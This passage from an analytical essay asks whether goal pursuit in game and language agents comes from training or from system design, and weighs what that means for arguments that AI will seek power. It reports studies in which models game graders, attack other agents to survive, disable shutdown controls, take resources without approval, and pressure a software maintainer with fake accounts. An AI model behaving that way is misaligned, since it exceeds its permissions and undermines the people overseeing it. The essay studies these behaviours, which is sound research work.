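The account is harder to apply to newer agents. Shanahan and colleagues limit their argument to base models, whereas SIMA 2's developers trained it further on gameplay and then with reinforcement learning. According to *Simulators*, reinforcement learning tends to erase the distinction between a trained policy and the agent it simulates. The essay's point about incentives also fails for SIMA 2, because its key presses determine which images it receives next and training rewards it for reaching the right ones.

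Drexler accepts that reinforcement learning, imitation of people, and some system designs can all produce goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour, but calls this "contingent agency" because developers could make different choices. The disagreement with people who attribute goal pursuit to training is therefore partly about what counts as the default. If developers routinely use reinforcement learning on long tasks, its effects will be common whether or not developers could have avoided them.

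### Goal pursuit learned in training

On the opposing view, a prompt can only draw on abilities that training has already put into the weights. To predict human writing well, a network has to predict what people will do to get what they want, so pretraining teaches it which actions achieve which goals. Instruction tuning then makes it more likely to treat a user's request as the goal. Reinforcement learning on long tasks adds persistence, because a model that recovers from a setback is more likely to earn the reward than one that gives up. After this training, the model needs only a short prompt and some way to act in order to pursue a goal.

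This view explains why the same scaffold achieves much less with a weaker model. Voyager, for example, discovered far fewer items when GPT-3.5 wrote its code.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) extends the view to more worrying behaviour, including deception, attempts to protect goals from change, and resistance to shutdown. It describes these as "ordinary consequences of the current training paradigms". But tests that reveal such behaviour also use prompts and tools that someone designed, so they can't show that training alone is enough to produce it.

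Another argument is that if models get better at long tasks, they must also be getting better at wanting things, at least in the sense that an observer could detect from their behaviour. Nobody can write a complete plan for an hour of Minecraft in advance, because the player will get lost, fall into lava or run out of food. Whatever completes the task must therefore keep returning to the same goal after each surprise.

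Goal pursuit by the whole system is weak evidence that the model itself has the goal. After every unexpected event, a program could prompt a model for the action most likely to lead to diamonds, and the combined system would keep returning to diamonds. But the model would respond equally well to a prompt about wool, so whoever writes the prompt controls the target. A network that had its own goal in a stronger sense would keep working towards diamonds after the prompt changed.

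### The whole system as the agent

*Simulators* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who compared GPT-3 to an engine that can drive many agents. He suggested that perhaps people should assess the systems GPT-3 drives for agency, rather than the model itself.

Two other philosophers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, develop this idea for what they call language agents, including Voyager. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town in which each resident has a written backstory and a growing file of memories. GPT-3.5 rates how important each memory is, draws general conclusions from the memories, writes a plan for the next day, and can revise the plan as things happen. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking people for their votes.

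Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a language model alone can't form memories or carry out long-term plans. The file can't do anything alone either. On their account, the sentence about the election works as a desire because the program keeps giving it to a model that can work out how to satisfy it, and then turns the model's answers into actions.

Similarly, a company can pursue an expansion plan for twenty years even if none of the people who wrote it stay that long.

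However, this view is too easy to defend if everything an agent needs counts as part of its goal pursuit. Voyager needs Mineflayer, which needs a computer with electricity, so all of these would count. A more useful rule would count a part only if changing it can change which outcome the system returns to after a disturbance. The aim in Voyager's prompt clearly counts under this rule, and so does GPT-4, since another model might interpret that aim differently. The function for attacking a monster doesn't count, because breaking it would only make some outcomes harder to reach.

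Even with this rule, calling the whole system the agent can hide an important difference between two systems that count as agents. One may keep its aim in a file that anyone can edit, while the other may have a preference in its weights that only further training can remove.

### Prompted models are trained policies too

A prompted language model is itself a trained policy, although people often frame the dispute as a choice between the two. Developers trained it to map the text it receives, including the prompt, to probabilities for what comes next.

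Everitt and colleagues write a policy as π(a | x), the probability of action a given input x, and note that an agent able to take on different goals receives the task as part of x. Separating the goal g from the rest of the observation o gives two kinds of policy:

π(a | o) and π(a | o, g)

The version of VPT trained to make diamond pickaxes takes no goal as input. Dreamer 4 does, but the input only selects one of twenty tasks. STEVE-1 accepts a vector made from a short phrase or a video clip. SIMA 1 accepts typed instructions, but only within the vocabulary of its gameplay recordings. SIMA 2 can take a goal written in French, although all its gameplay data was in English.

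The breadth of a network's training therefore matters. Broad training lets people give the network new goals in words, while narrow training fixes what it can be asked to do, with many degrees in between. A planner can also extend what a narrowly trained policy can do by arranging its few tasks in new orders, as JARVIS-1 does with STEVE-1.

The same training method can produce a policy that pursues one fixed task or one that follows many instructions. Reinforcement learning gave VPT a single fixed task but trained SIMA 2 to follow many instructions. Imitation can also produce a broad or narrow policy, depending on how varied the instructions in the recordings are.

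Broad training needs many goals, and someone has to choose them. The SIMA Team observe that, until recently, reinforcement learning researchers had largely avoided the questions of which goals an agent should pursue and how to measure its progress. Researchers can't avoid these questions in an open world. For SIMA 2, people supplied many of the tasks and the programs that checked the results, so much of what training put into the weights began as design decisions.

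### Four parts of goal pursuit

The dispute is clearer when goal pursuit is divided into the content of the goal, the choice of means, persistence, and execution. The table shows where each part resides in three agents.

| | Voyager | JARVIS-1 | SIMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal content | The researchers' sentence in a prompt, which GPT-4 turns into tasks | The task in the planner's prompt | The user's instruction |
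| Choice of means | GPT-4, with help from saved programs and error messages | GPT, with help from saved plans | The fine-tuned Gemini network |
| Persistence | The scaffold, which allows four attempts and lists failed tasks | The scaffold, which keeps the task and requests a new plan after a failure | Probably the network for short tasks; Gemini Pro's written summary, if connected, for longer ones |
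| Execution | Mineflayer, which people wrote by hand | STEVE-1, trained separately, with crafting left to the game environment | The same Gemini network |

In all three agents, the main goal comes from outside the trained networks. This supports the view that the design of the deployed system supplies the goals, though the networks still have to interpret them. Voyager's goal, "Discover as many diverse things as possible", doesn't mention green dye, but Voyager made some because GPT-4 treated it as a new thing worth having. Whether making green dye counts as part of the goal or as a means to it depends on how broadly one describes the goal.

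The choice of means depends mostly on a trained network in each case, which favours the training view. The scaffolds of the two older agents help by storing what worked and reporting what went wrong. But no program in either scaffold works out what the agent needs for every possible inventory, such as wood when it lacks a pickaxe, so the network has to do this.

How an agent came to be able to carry out actions is weak evidence about whether training or system design produces its goal pursuit. People programmed that ability in Voyager and trained it in SIMA 2, and an agent could have the same goal either way.

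The conflict is over persistence, which requires an agent to keep a record of its goal and to try again after failing. Voyager's scaffold does both. In SIMA 2, the scaffold keeps the instruction in the network's recent history, but the network selects the next action when, for example, the agent misses a tree with its axe. The network's training rewarded success and included examples of correcting mistakes, so it probably learned to try again. The SIMA Team don't report a test that repeatedly blocks the agent's attempts. Such a test would show how long the agent persists and whether it tries something new.

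### How fully models use their abilities

Everitt and colleagues came close to isolating what training contributes to persistence. They gave several models the same block-stacking tasks in a simple loop, in which a model writes an action and receives the result. The models had no separate planner, critic or skill library, so differences between them can't come from the scaffold.

The researchers simulate how well a model would do if it used its skills fully. Suppose three blocks are 9, 8 and 7.5 cm tall and the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The simulation takes errors the model made when its only task was to measure a block, such as 0, −0.4 and +0.3 cm, and adds them to the true heights. The blocks then appear to be 9, 7.6 and 7.8 cm tall, so the simulated model picks the first and third and gets a tower of 16.5 cm instead of 17. The average of 10,000 such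 simulations is the expected score for a model that measures as carefully when building a tower as when measuring is its only task.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks by how fully they used their skills, and the researchers take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a property of the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use. In one task, the models had to choose an arrangement of blocks and then build it, while the environment replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes added irrelevant text from Wikipedia. These two models carried out their plans about as well as when building was the whole task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when they only had to build, but no better than the others at the larger task.

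A model can therefore show some persistence without a scaffold that prompts it to try again. It still needs the loop, which returns the result of each action and lets the model act again.

Everitt and colleagues tested how much a prompt can change a model's effort by telling Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its performance and discouragement made it worse, but even with encouragement it fell far short of what its measuring skill allowed. This favours the view that training produces the goal pursuit, though the evidence comes from one model and one task.

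In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. A programmer could have made the scaffold require five measurements of each block, and the agent would then have looked more determined without any change to the model.

The researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. A text predictor might do this, since it can continue both sides of an exchange. A scaffold can prevent it by stopping the model after each action and inserting the real result.

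The tests don't show which stage of training produced the differences, because they used only finished models. They also measure only effort towards the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would compete with careful measurement. A better comparison would test one model after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after reinforcement learning, each in both a bare loop and a scaffold like Voyager's. If the base model did nearly as well as the finished one in the scaffold, after correcting for skill, that would strongly support the deployment view. If the finished model persisted in the bare loop while the base model gave up in both setups, that would strongly support the training view.

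Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on grids that they had mirrored, rotated, or changed by swapping the starting square with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, which is some evidence that it could adopt whichever square the text marked as the goal.

But training can add preferences that a reader of the prompt wouldn't expect. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Nobody had asked it to collect keys, so the attraction most likely came from training. The model still pursued its assigned goal, and this attraction falls far short of a long-term goal of collecting keys.

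Arghal and colleagues also found that after the model wrote out its reasoning, the network's activity contained less information about the whole grid and later moves and focused more on the next move. They kept the whole grid visible because language-model agents, including leading ones, did poorly when part of it was hidden, often retracing their steps. An agent that can't see the whole grid needs some record of where it has been, and its weights can't provide one because they don't change during play.

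### Have scaffolds become simpler?

If goal pursuit comes increasingly from training, better models should need less scaffolding. This has happened with planning in games. Voyager needed a separate prompt to propose tasks, but the four Gemini 4 Argon agents that killed the Ender Dragon planned the steps themselves. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own pathfinding program.

The general instructions for the Minecraft agents still included checking their results and keeping notes. In Voyager, the critic and memory did these jobs. The newer model could do them without a dedicated program, so a few sentences of instruction were enough.

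Memory, by contrast, has remained important. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra still did much better when the scaffold preserved its hidden reasoning than when it could carry forward only its own notes. Better training may help a model write more useful notes, but something outside the weights has to store them.

It's also unclear how much of the simplification came from training on long tasks, because newer models are also better at programming and have seen more text about Minecraft. Voyager's prompts and code have been public since 2023, so later models may have learned from them too. If so, part of the old scaffold is now in the weights, and a planning method that began as a design decision would look like an ability the model had all along.

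## What follows for the argument that trained agents seek power by default?

Whether training or system design produces goal pursuit matters for a well-known argument about catastrophic risk from AI. The argument builds on work by Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. A simple version has four steps:

1. Training capable AI systems produces agents that pursue goals.
2. Power helps with almost any goal. It includes resources, continued operation and freedom from interference.
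3. Capable agents will therefore seek power by default, whatever their goals are.
4. A sufficiently capable agent that seeks power could permanently take control away from people.

Game agents bear mainly on step 1. In Voyager, JARVIS-1 and SIMA 2, people stated the main goal in words, and trained networks supplied much of the ability to reach it. These agents support step 1 if it means only that training produces networks that can pursue whatever goal someone gives them, but they are evidence against it if it means that training by itself gives a system a goal.

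That weaker reading may be enough for the rest of the argument. If a user tells a capable agent to collect as many diamonds as possible, power would help it just as much as if the goal had come from training. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that people will probably choose to build increasingly goal-directed systems, because systems that can carry out complex plans can replace human labour.

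### Iron for a pickaxe

Voyager's tool-making shows on a small scale why step 2 is plausible, though making a useful tool falls far short of seeking power. A pickaxe helps with most things in Minecraft, so players with very different goals would benefit from making one early.

Suppose the task is to craft one iron pickaxe. GPT-4 has to write a program that gets three iron ingots, and a fourth would not help. Once the critic approves the result, the scaffold requests a new task, which may not involve iron. Getting iron is a task-bound subgoal, because the task determines how much iron is enough and when to stop getting it.

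Accumulating power has no such stopping point. An agent seeking power would keep mining iron after it had made the pickaxe, even if the user then asked for a boat instead. It might also wall off the mine so that nobody else could use it. An observer could check for each of these behaviours.

Voyager's overall goal is open-ended, since there is nearly always something else to discover, and better tools would help it discover more. If Voyager reasoned as predicted in step 3, it would prioritize the most widely useful tools. But in the one run that found diamonds, it never made a diamond pickaxe. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single run and the prompt included an instruction to seek variety.

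An agent might accumulate resources even when its task specifies a fixed quantity. Pickaxes break and players lose their belongings, so an agent that tried to make success as certain as possible would have a reason to gather spare iron and guard it. Voyager doesn't do this partly because its developers designed the scaffold to move on as soon as the critic judges that a task has succeeded.

### From useful to pursued

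*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges the move from step 2 to step 3. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about self-preservation, which may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of them taken together.

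Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. The best-known result is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down, a single state it can never leave, or enter a room with two states and move freely between them. Each of the three states gets a different reward at random, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. The highest reward is equally likely to be in any state, so the agent prefers the room two times out of three. If the room had nine states, it would prefer the room nine times out of ten. Turner and colleagues prove a general version by counting the ways to reassign the same rewards to different states. At least as many of these assignments favour keeping more options open as favour the reverse.

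Thorstad replies by adding Dreamland, a large group of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. In each state it might count a different sheep. If Dreamland had 97 states, the highest reward would be there 97 times out of 100, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there to count sheep. If that is right, developers have an easy way to keep agents harmless. If it is absurd, because an agent would value all the sheep states about equally, then the number of states is also weak evidence about whether an agent would avoid shutdown.

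He also objects that counting possible rewards doesn't predict what training will produce. If his values were reassigned at random, he might prefer robbing an old woman to helping her across the street, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. The goal in Voyager's prompt, for example, is a sentence its developers chose, so a random draw from all possible goals would model it poorly.

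This criticism weakens the theorem more than it weakens the worry. Training isn't random, but it can still miss what developers intended, as it did with the simulated robot that learned to satisfy its judge without assembling the nut. Thorstad thinks that language models understand human values too well for such errors to become catastrophic. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. But a model's statements about an action are weak evidence of whether it would take that action. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

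Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals as a random assignment of values to outcomes, and argues that power is useful for most such goals under several definitions of power. But he proves that no definition of this kind can rank every pair of options. In Minecraft, for example, a boat is better for some goals and a pickaxe for others, so knowing that an agent wants power wouldn't tell us which it will make. Complete control of the game would be better than either for nearly any goal. Tarsney therefore concludes that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. No game agent has been in that position, so their modest behaviour is little evidence of how an agent in that position would act.

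### Goals written in plain language

The most direct argument that agents like Voyager are safer is in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They argue that storing an agent's goals and plans as ordinary sentences avoids or reduces three problems with training: rewards that don't match what people want, goals that carry over wrongly to new situations, and networks that nobody can interpret.

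To show how much this could matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Joe Carlsmith's probability estimates for four claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Each estimate assumes that AGI is developed and that the earlier claims are true. They then lower the first three estimates, by a lot in one example and by less in another.

| Claim | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Small reduction |
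|---|---|---|---|
| Systems unlikely to seek power are much harder to build than similar systems that may | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The final row depends entirely on the sizes of the reductions, which the philosophers chose as illustrations. The case therefore depends on how well plain-language goals deal with each of the three problems.

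A reward can fail to match what people want. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the red brick over instead. With a language agent, a user can write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model has enough general knowledge to tell that flipping a brick isn't stacking it.

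This reasoning applies to Voyager, whose developers never wrote a reward. It applies less well to SIMA 2. Users also give SIMA 2 goals in words, but programs and a Gemini judge scored its behaviour during training. A mistake in those scores could affect how it carries out any instruction. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini anticipated that language agents would struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation, and that this would push developers back towards reinforcement learning. They suggested limiting such training to modules for narrow tasks. JARVIS-1, with its separate controller, is close to that design, but SIMA 2 uses the same network to reason and act.

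Another experiment trained agents to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. When moved to a world with many keys and few chests, the agents kept collecting keys. Rewarding an agent for reaching a goal also rewards whatever reliably leads to it, so the agent may come to pursue the means for its own sake. This route to power-seeking differs from the one in steps 2 and 3. An agent that always gathered resources during training might keep doing so out of habit, without reasoning about what the resources were for.

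Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to collect only as many keys as it needs, because the model understands what keys are for. Thorstad likewise says that any current language model can explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake. But GPT-OSS-20B sometimes fetched useless keys in Arghal and colleagues' grid world, so a language model can have the habit of collecting keys it doesn't need too.

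A goal may also fail to cover a situation that nobody foresaw. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a language agent that mines the seabed, out of contact with people, and discovers an intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They concede a real danger that the agent would keep mining. They reply that a person might do the same, and that the agent's reasoning would probably still be readable afterwards.

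**Networks that nobody can interpret.** Anyone who opens a language agent's files can read its goals and plans, but critics point out that the English sentences in them need not have their usual meaning. A programmer could build an agent that stores the opposite of every task and reverses it before acting. An agent whose file contained "do not write a poem" would then write one.

The two philosophers accept that people must know an agent's architecture to interpret its stored text. They claim only that, for any given agent, someone who studies the architecture can work out how to translate the text. This is easy for Voyager, which has a short public program. It is harder when a model writes notes in its own shorthand, as GPT-6 Astra did, or when a company hides part of the model's reasoning. Even a correct translation shows only what the scaffold does with a sentence, and a model's stated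 reasons may not be the ones that produced its plan.

Inchul Yum raised a different objection in 2024. If plain-language goals make agents easier to control, they also make them easier for criminals to control, and Yum thinks the harm would outweigh the benefit. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees there may be a trade-off but says Yum makes the wrong comparison. Many of the harms Yum lists, such as better surveillance, would come from general progress in AI anyway. Yum would have to show that easier control increases the risk of misuse by more than it reduces the risk of agents escaping control, and he leaves the risk of escape out of his list.

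### When the worry moves to the language model

In Voyager, GPT-4 worked out most of the means. If the danger comes from reasoning about means and ends, reading a file that states the goal may not reveal it, because the reasoning happens in a network that developers trained.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model, GPT-10, that has developed goals of its own. When an agent's program prompts the model to plan a Valentine's Day party, the model might write a plan that secretly serves those goals. They think this would be very difficult. Nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, and it has no information about how the agent works. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it could follow a long-term plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could find them.

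Critics reply that a capable model could infer its situation from the prompt. A prompt that lists failed attempts and explains what went wrong in each looks very much like the product of a loop. The model also might not need to store a secret plan if similar prompts led it to the same plan every time.

The critics have the stronger argument. Voyager's prompt for writing code already included the previous program and its error message, which makes it fairly clear that something is running the code. More recent developers also train models specifically to act, as the SIMA Team did with Gemini. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had suggested that it would be safer to improve agents' memory and tools while leaving the reasoning to a model no stronger than GPT-4, but developers have improved the models as well.

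Training can also give a model aims that aren't in its prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to detect one such aim. The method fine-tunes a model on invented documents to give it opposite beliefs about what its grader prefers, then measures how much its behaviour differs. Models trained by reinforcement learning, without safety training, tended to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. On some coding and alignment tasks, this tendency grew during the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3. One model added irrelevant code because a hidden grading file checked for it.

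Trying to please a grader isn't the same as seeking power, and these versions of o3 had not had the safety training that companies normally add. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's only goals are the ones people write down for it.

### Does reinforcement learning make models more power-seeking?

In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues wrote InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios, to study whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, deception, hiding unwanted behaviour and strategically appearing aligned. In one, the model helps to organise a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt includes an invitation to describe steps that people might not immediately notice. Another language model judges whether the answer shows the behaviour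 being tested.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used these scenarios to test OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers published versions from many points in its training.

| Point in training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitating written examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | 38.2% |
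| 200 steps into reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| 800 steps | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The rate peaked early in reinforcement learning but ended below its starting point. It should have kept rising if the training steadily made models more inclined to seek power. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell, from 35.5% before reinforcement learning to 22.4% after. The early peak is less certain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers from that stage, compared with 88% for the final version.

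These results count against the simplest version of step 3, in which any reinforcement learning pushes a model towards seeking power. They provide little evidence about training on long tasks. OLMo's training rewarded results that a program could check, such as correct answers in mathematics and working code, and Alparslan and colleagues point out that such rewards give a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. An agent that learns by running a business for a month might have a much stronger incentive.

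The prompt can matter far more than the stage of training. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested the same scenarios with two different short endings added to the prompt. One encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act, and the other forbade deception, resisting shutdown and similar behaviour. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model tuned to follow instructions, the rate of such behaviour was 81.7% with the first ending and 2.8% with the second. For the version with only pretraining, the rate fell less, from 60.0% to 25.4%.

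Later training therefore seems to have made Qwen3 better at adopting whichever attitude the prompt described. That fits the view that a model's goals come largely from its prompt. But Hoscilowicz reports no results without either ending, so the experiment can't show what the model does by default, which is what step 3 is about.

### Agents that can run out of energy

InstrumentalEval scores what models write, whereas Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, let language models act in a simple simulated world. Death in this world is permanent, unlike in Voyager's version of Minecraft. Agents move around a grid, use energy with every step, and die when it runs out. They can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or attack other agents, and the prompt never tells them to survive.

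In one test, two agents started side by side with little energy and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50%, and the two Claude models never. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. Every GPT-4o agent obeyed when the path was safe, but only a third did when it crossed lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed.

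Masumori and Ikegami offer weak evidence for their conclusion that pretraining on human writing gives models a survival instinct. Their prompt tells agents that they can kill others "to get their energy", so it supplies both the danger and the solution. When the researchers added a sentence saying the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attacks fell from 83% to 17%. A stable drive to survive shouldn't depend so much on one sentence, whereas a model that continues the story in its prompt might well behave differently in a game. All the reported rates in these two tests are also multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few trials for each model.

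An agent that turns back from the poison may not value survival for its own sake. It may retreat because it expects to die before it reaches the treasure, which would leave its task unfinished.

### Shortcuts that nobody asked for

A better test gives an agent ordinary work, avoids hinting at misbehaviour, and varies whether misbehaving would be useful. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) ran such a test on ten models, using seven office-like computer tasks. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut. For example, an agent that has to stop a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service can request an extension or take credits from another team without the required approval. Other shortcuts involve disabling shutdown controls or using an account with higher priority.

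The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The most informative results come from changing one condition at a time:

| Change | Effect on the rate of shortcuts |
|---|---|
| Block the official procedure | up 15.7 percentage points |
| Permit the shortcut | up 6.2 points |
| Permit the shortcut but make it useless | 7.6 points lower than when permitted and useful |
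| Say that success is critical | no change |

The agents mostly took shortcuts when these would help, as we would expect if taking them were a real subgoal. GPT-OSS-20B's tendency to go for useless keys looked more like a habit. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found in the individual runs that agents usually tried the official procedure first. In a follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts on blocked tasks from 13 of 18 runs to 4.

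These subgoals also seem limited to the task. In one run, GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after trying the permitted savings, and it took exactly 500 from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished. Taking the credits broke the rules, and an agent that did this at work could cause serious trouble, but GLM-5.1 took no more than the task required. The researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

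However, the tasks were short and the agents kept no memory between them, so they had no later use for spare credits. An agent that kept its memory and expected many more tasks would have a reason to build up a reserve. A test for open-ended accumulation would therefore have to run for much longer and count what the agent kept after each task.
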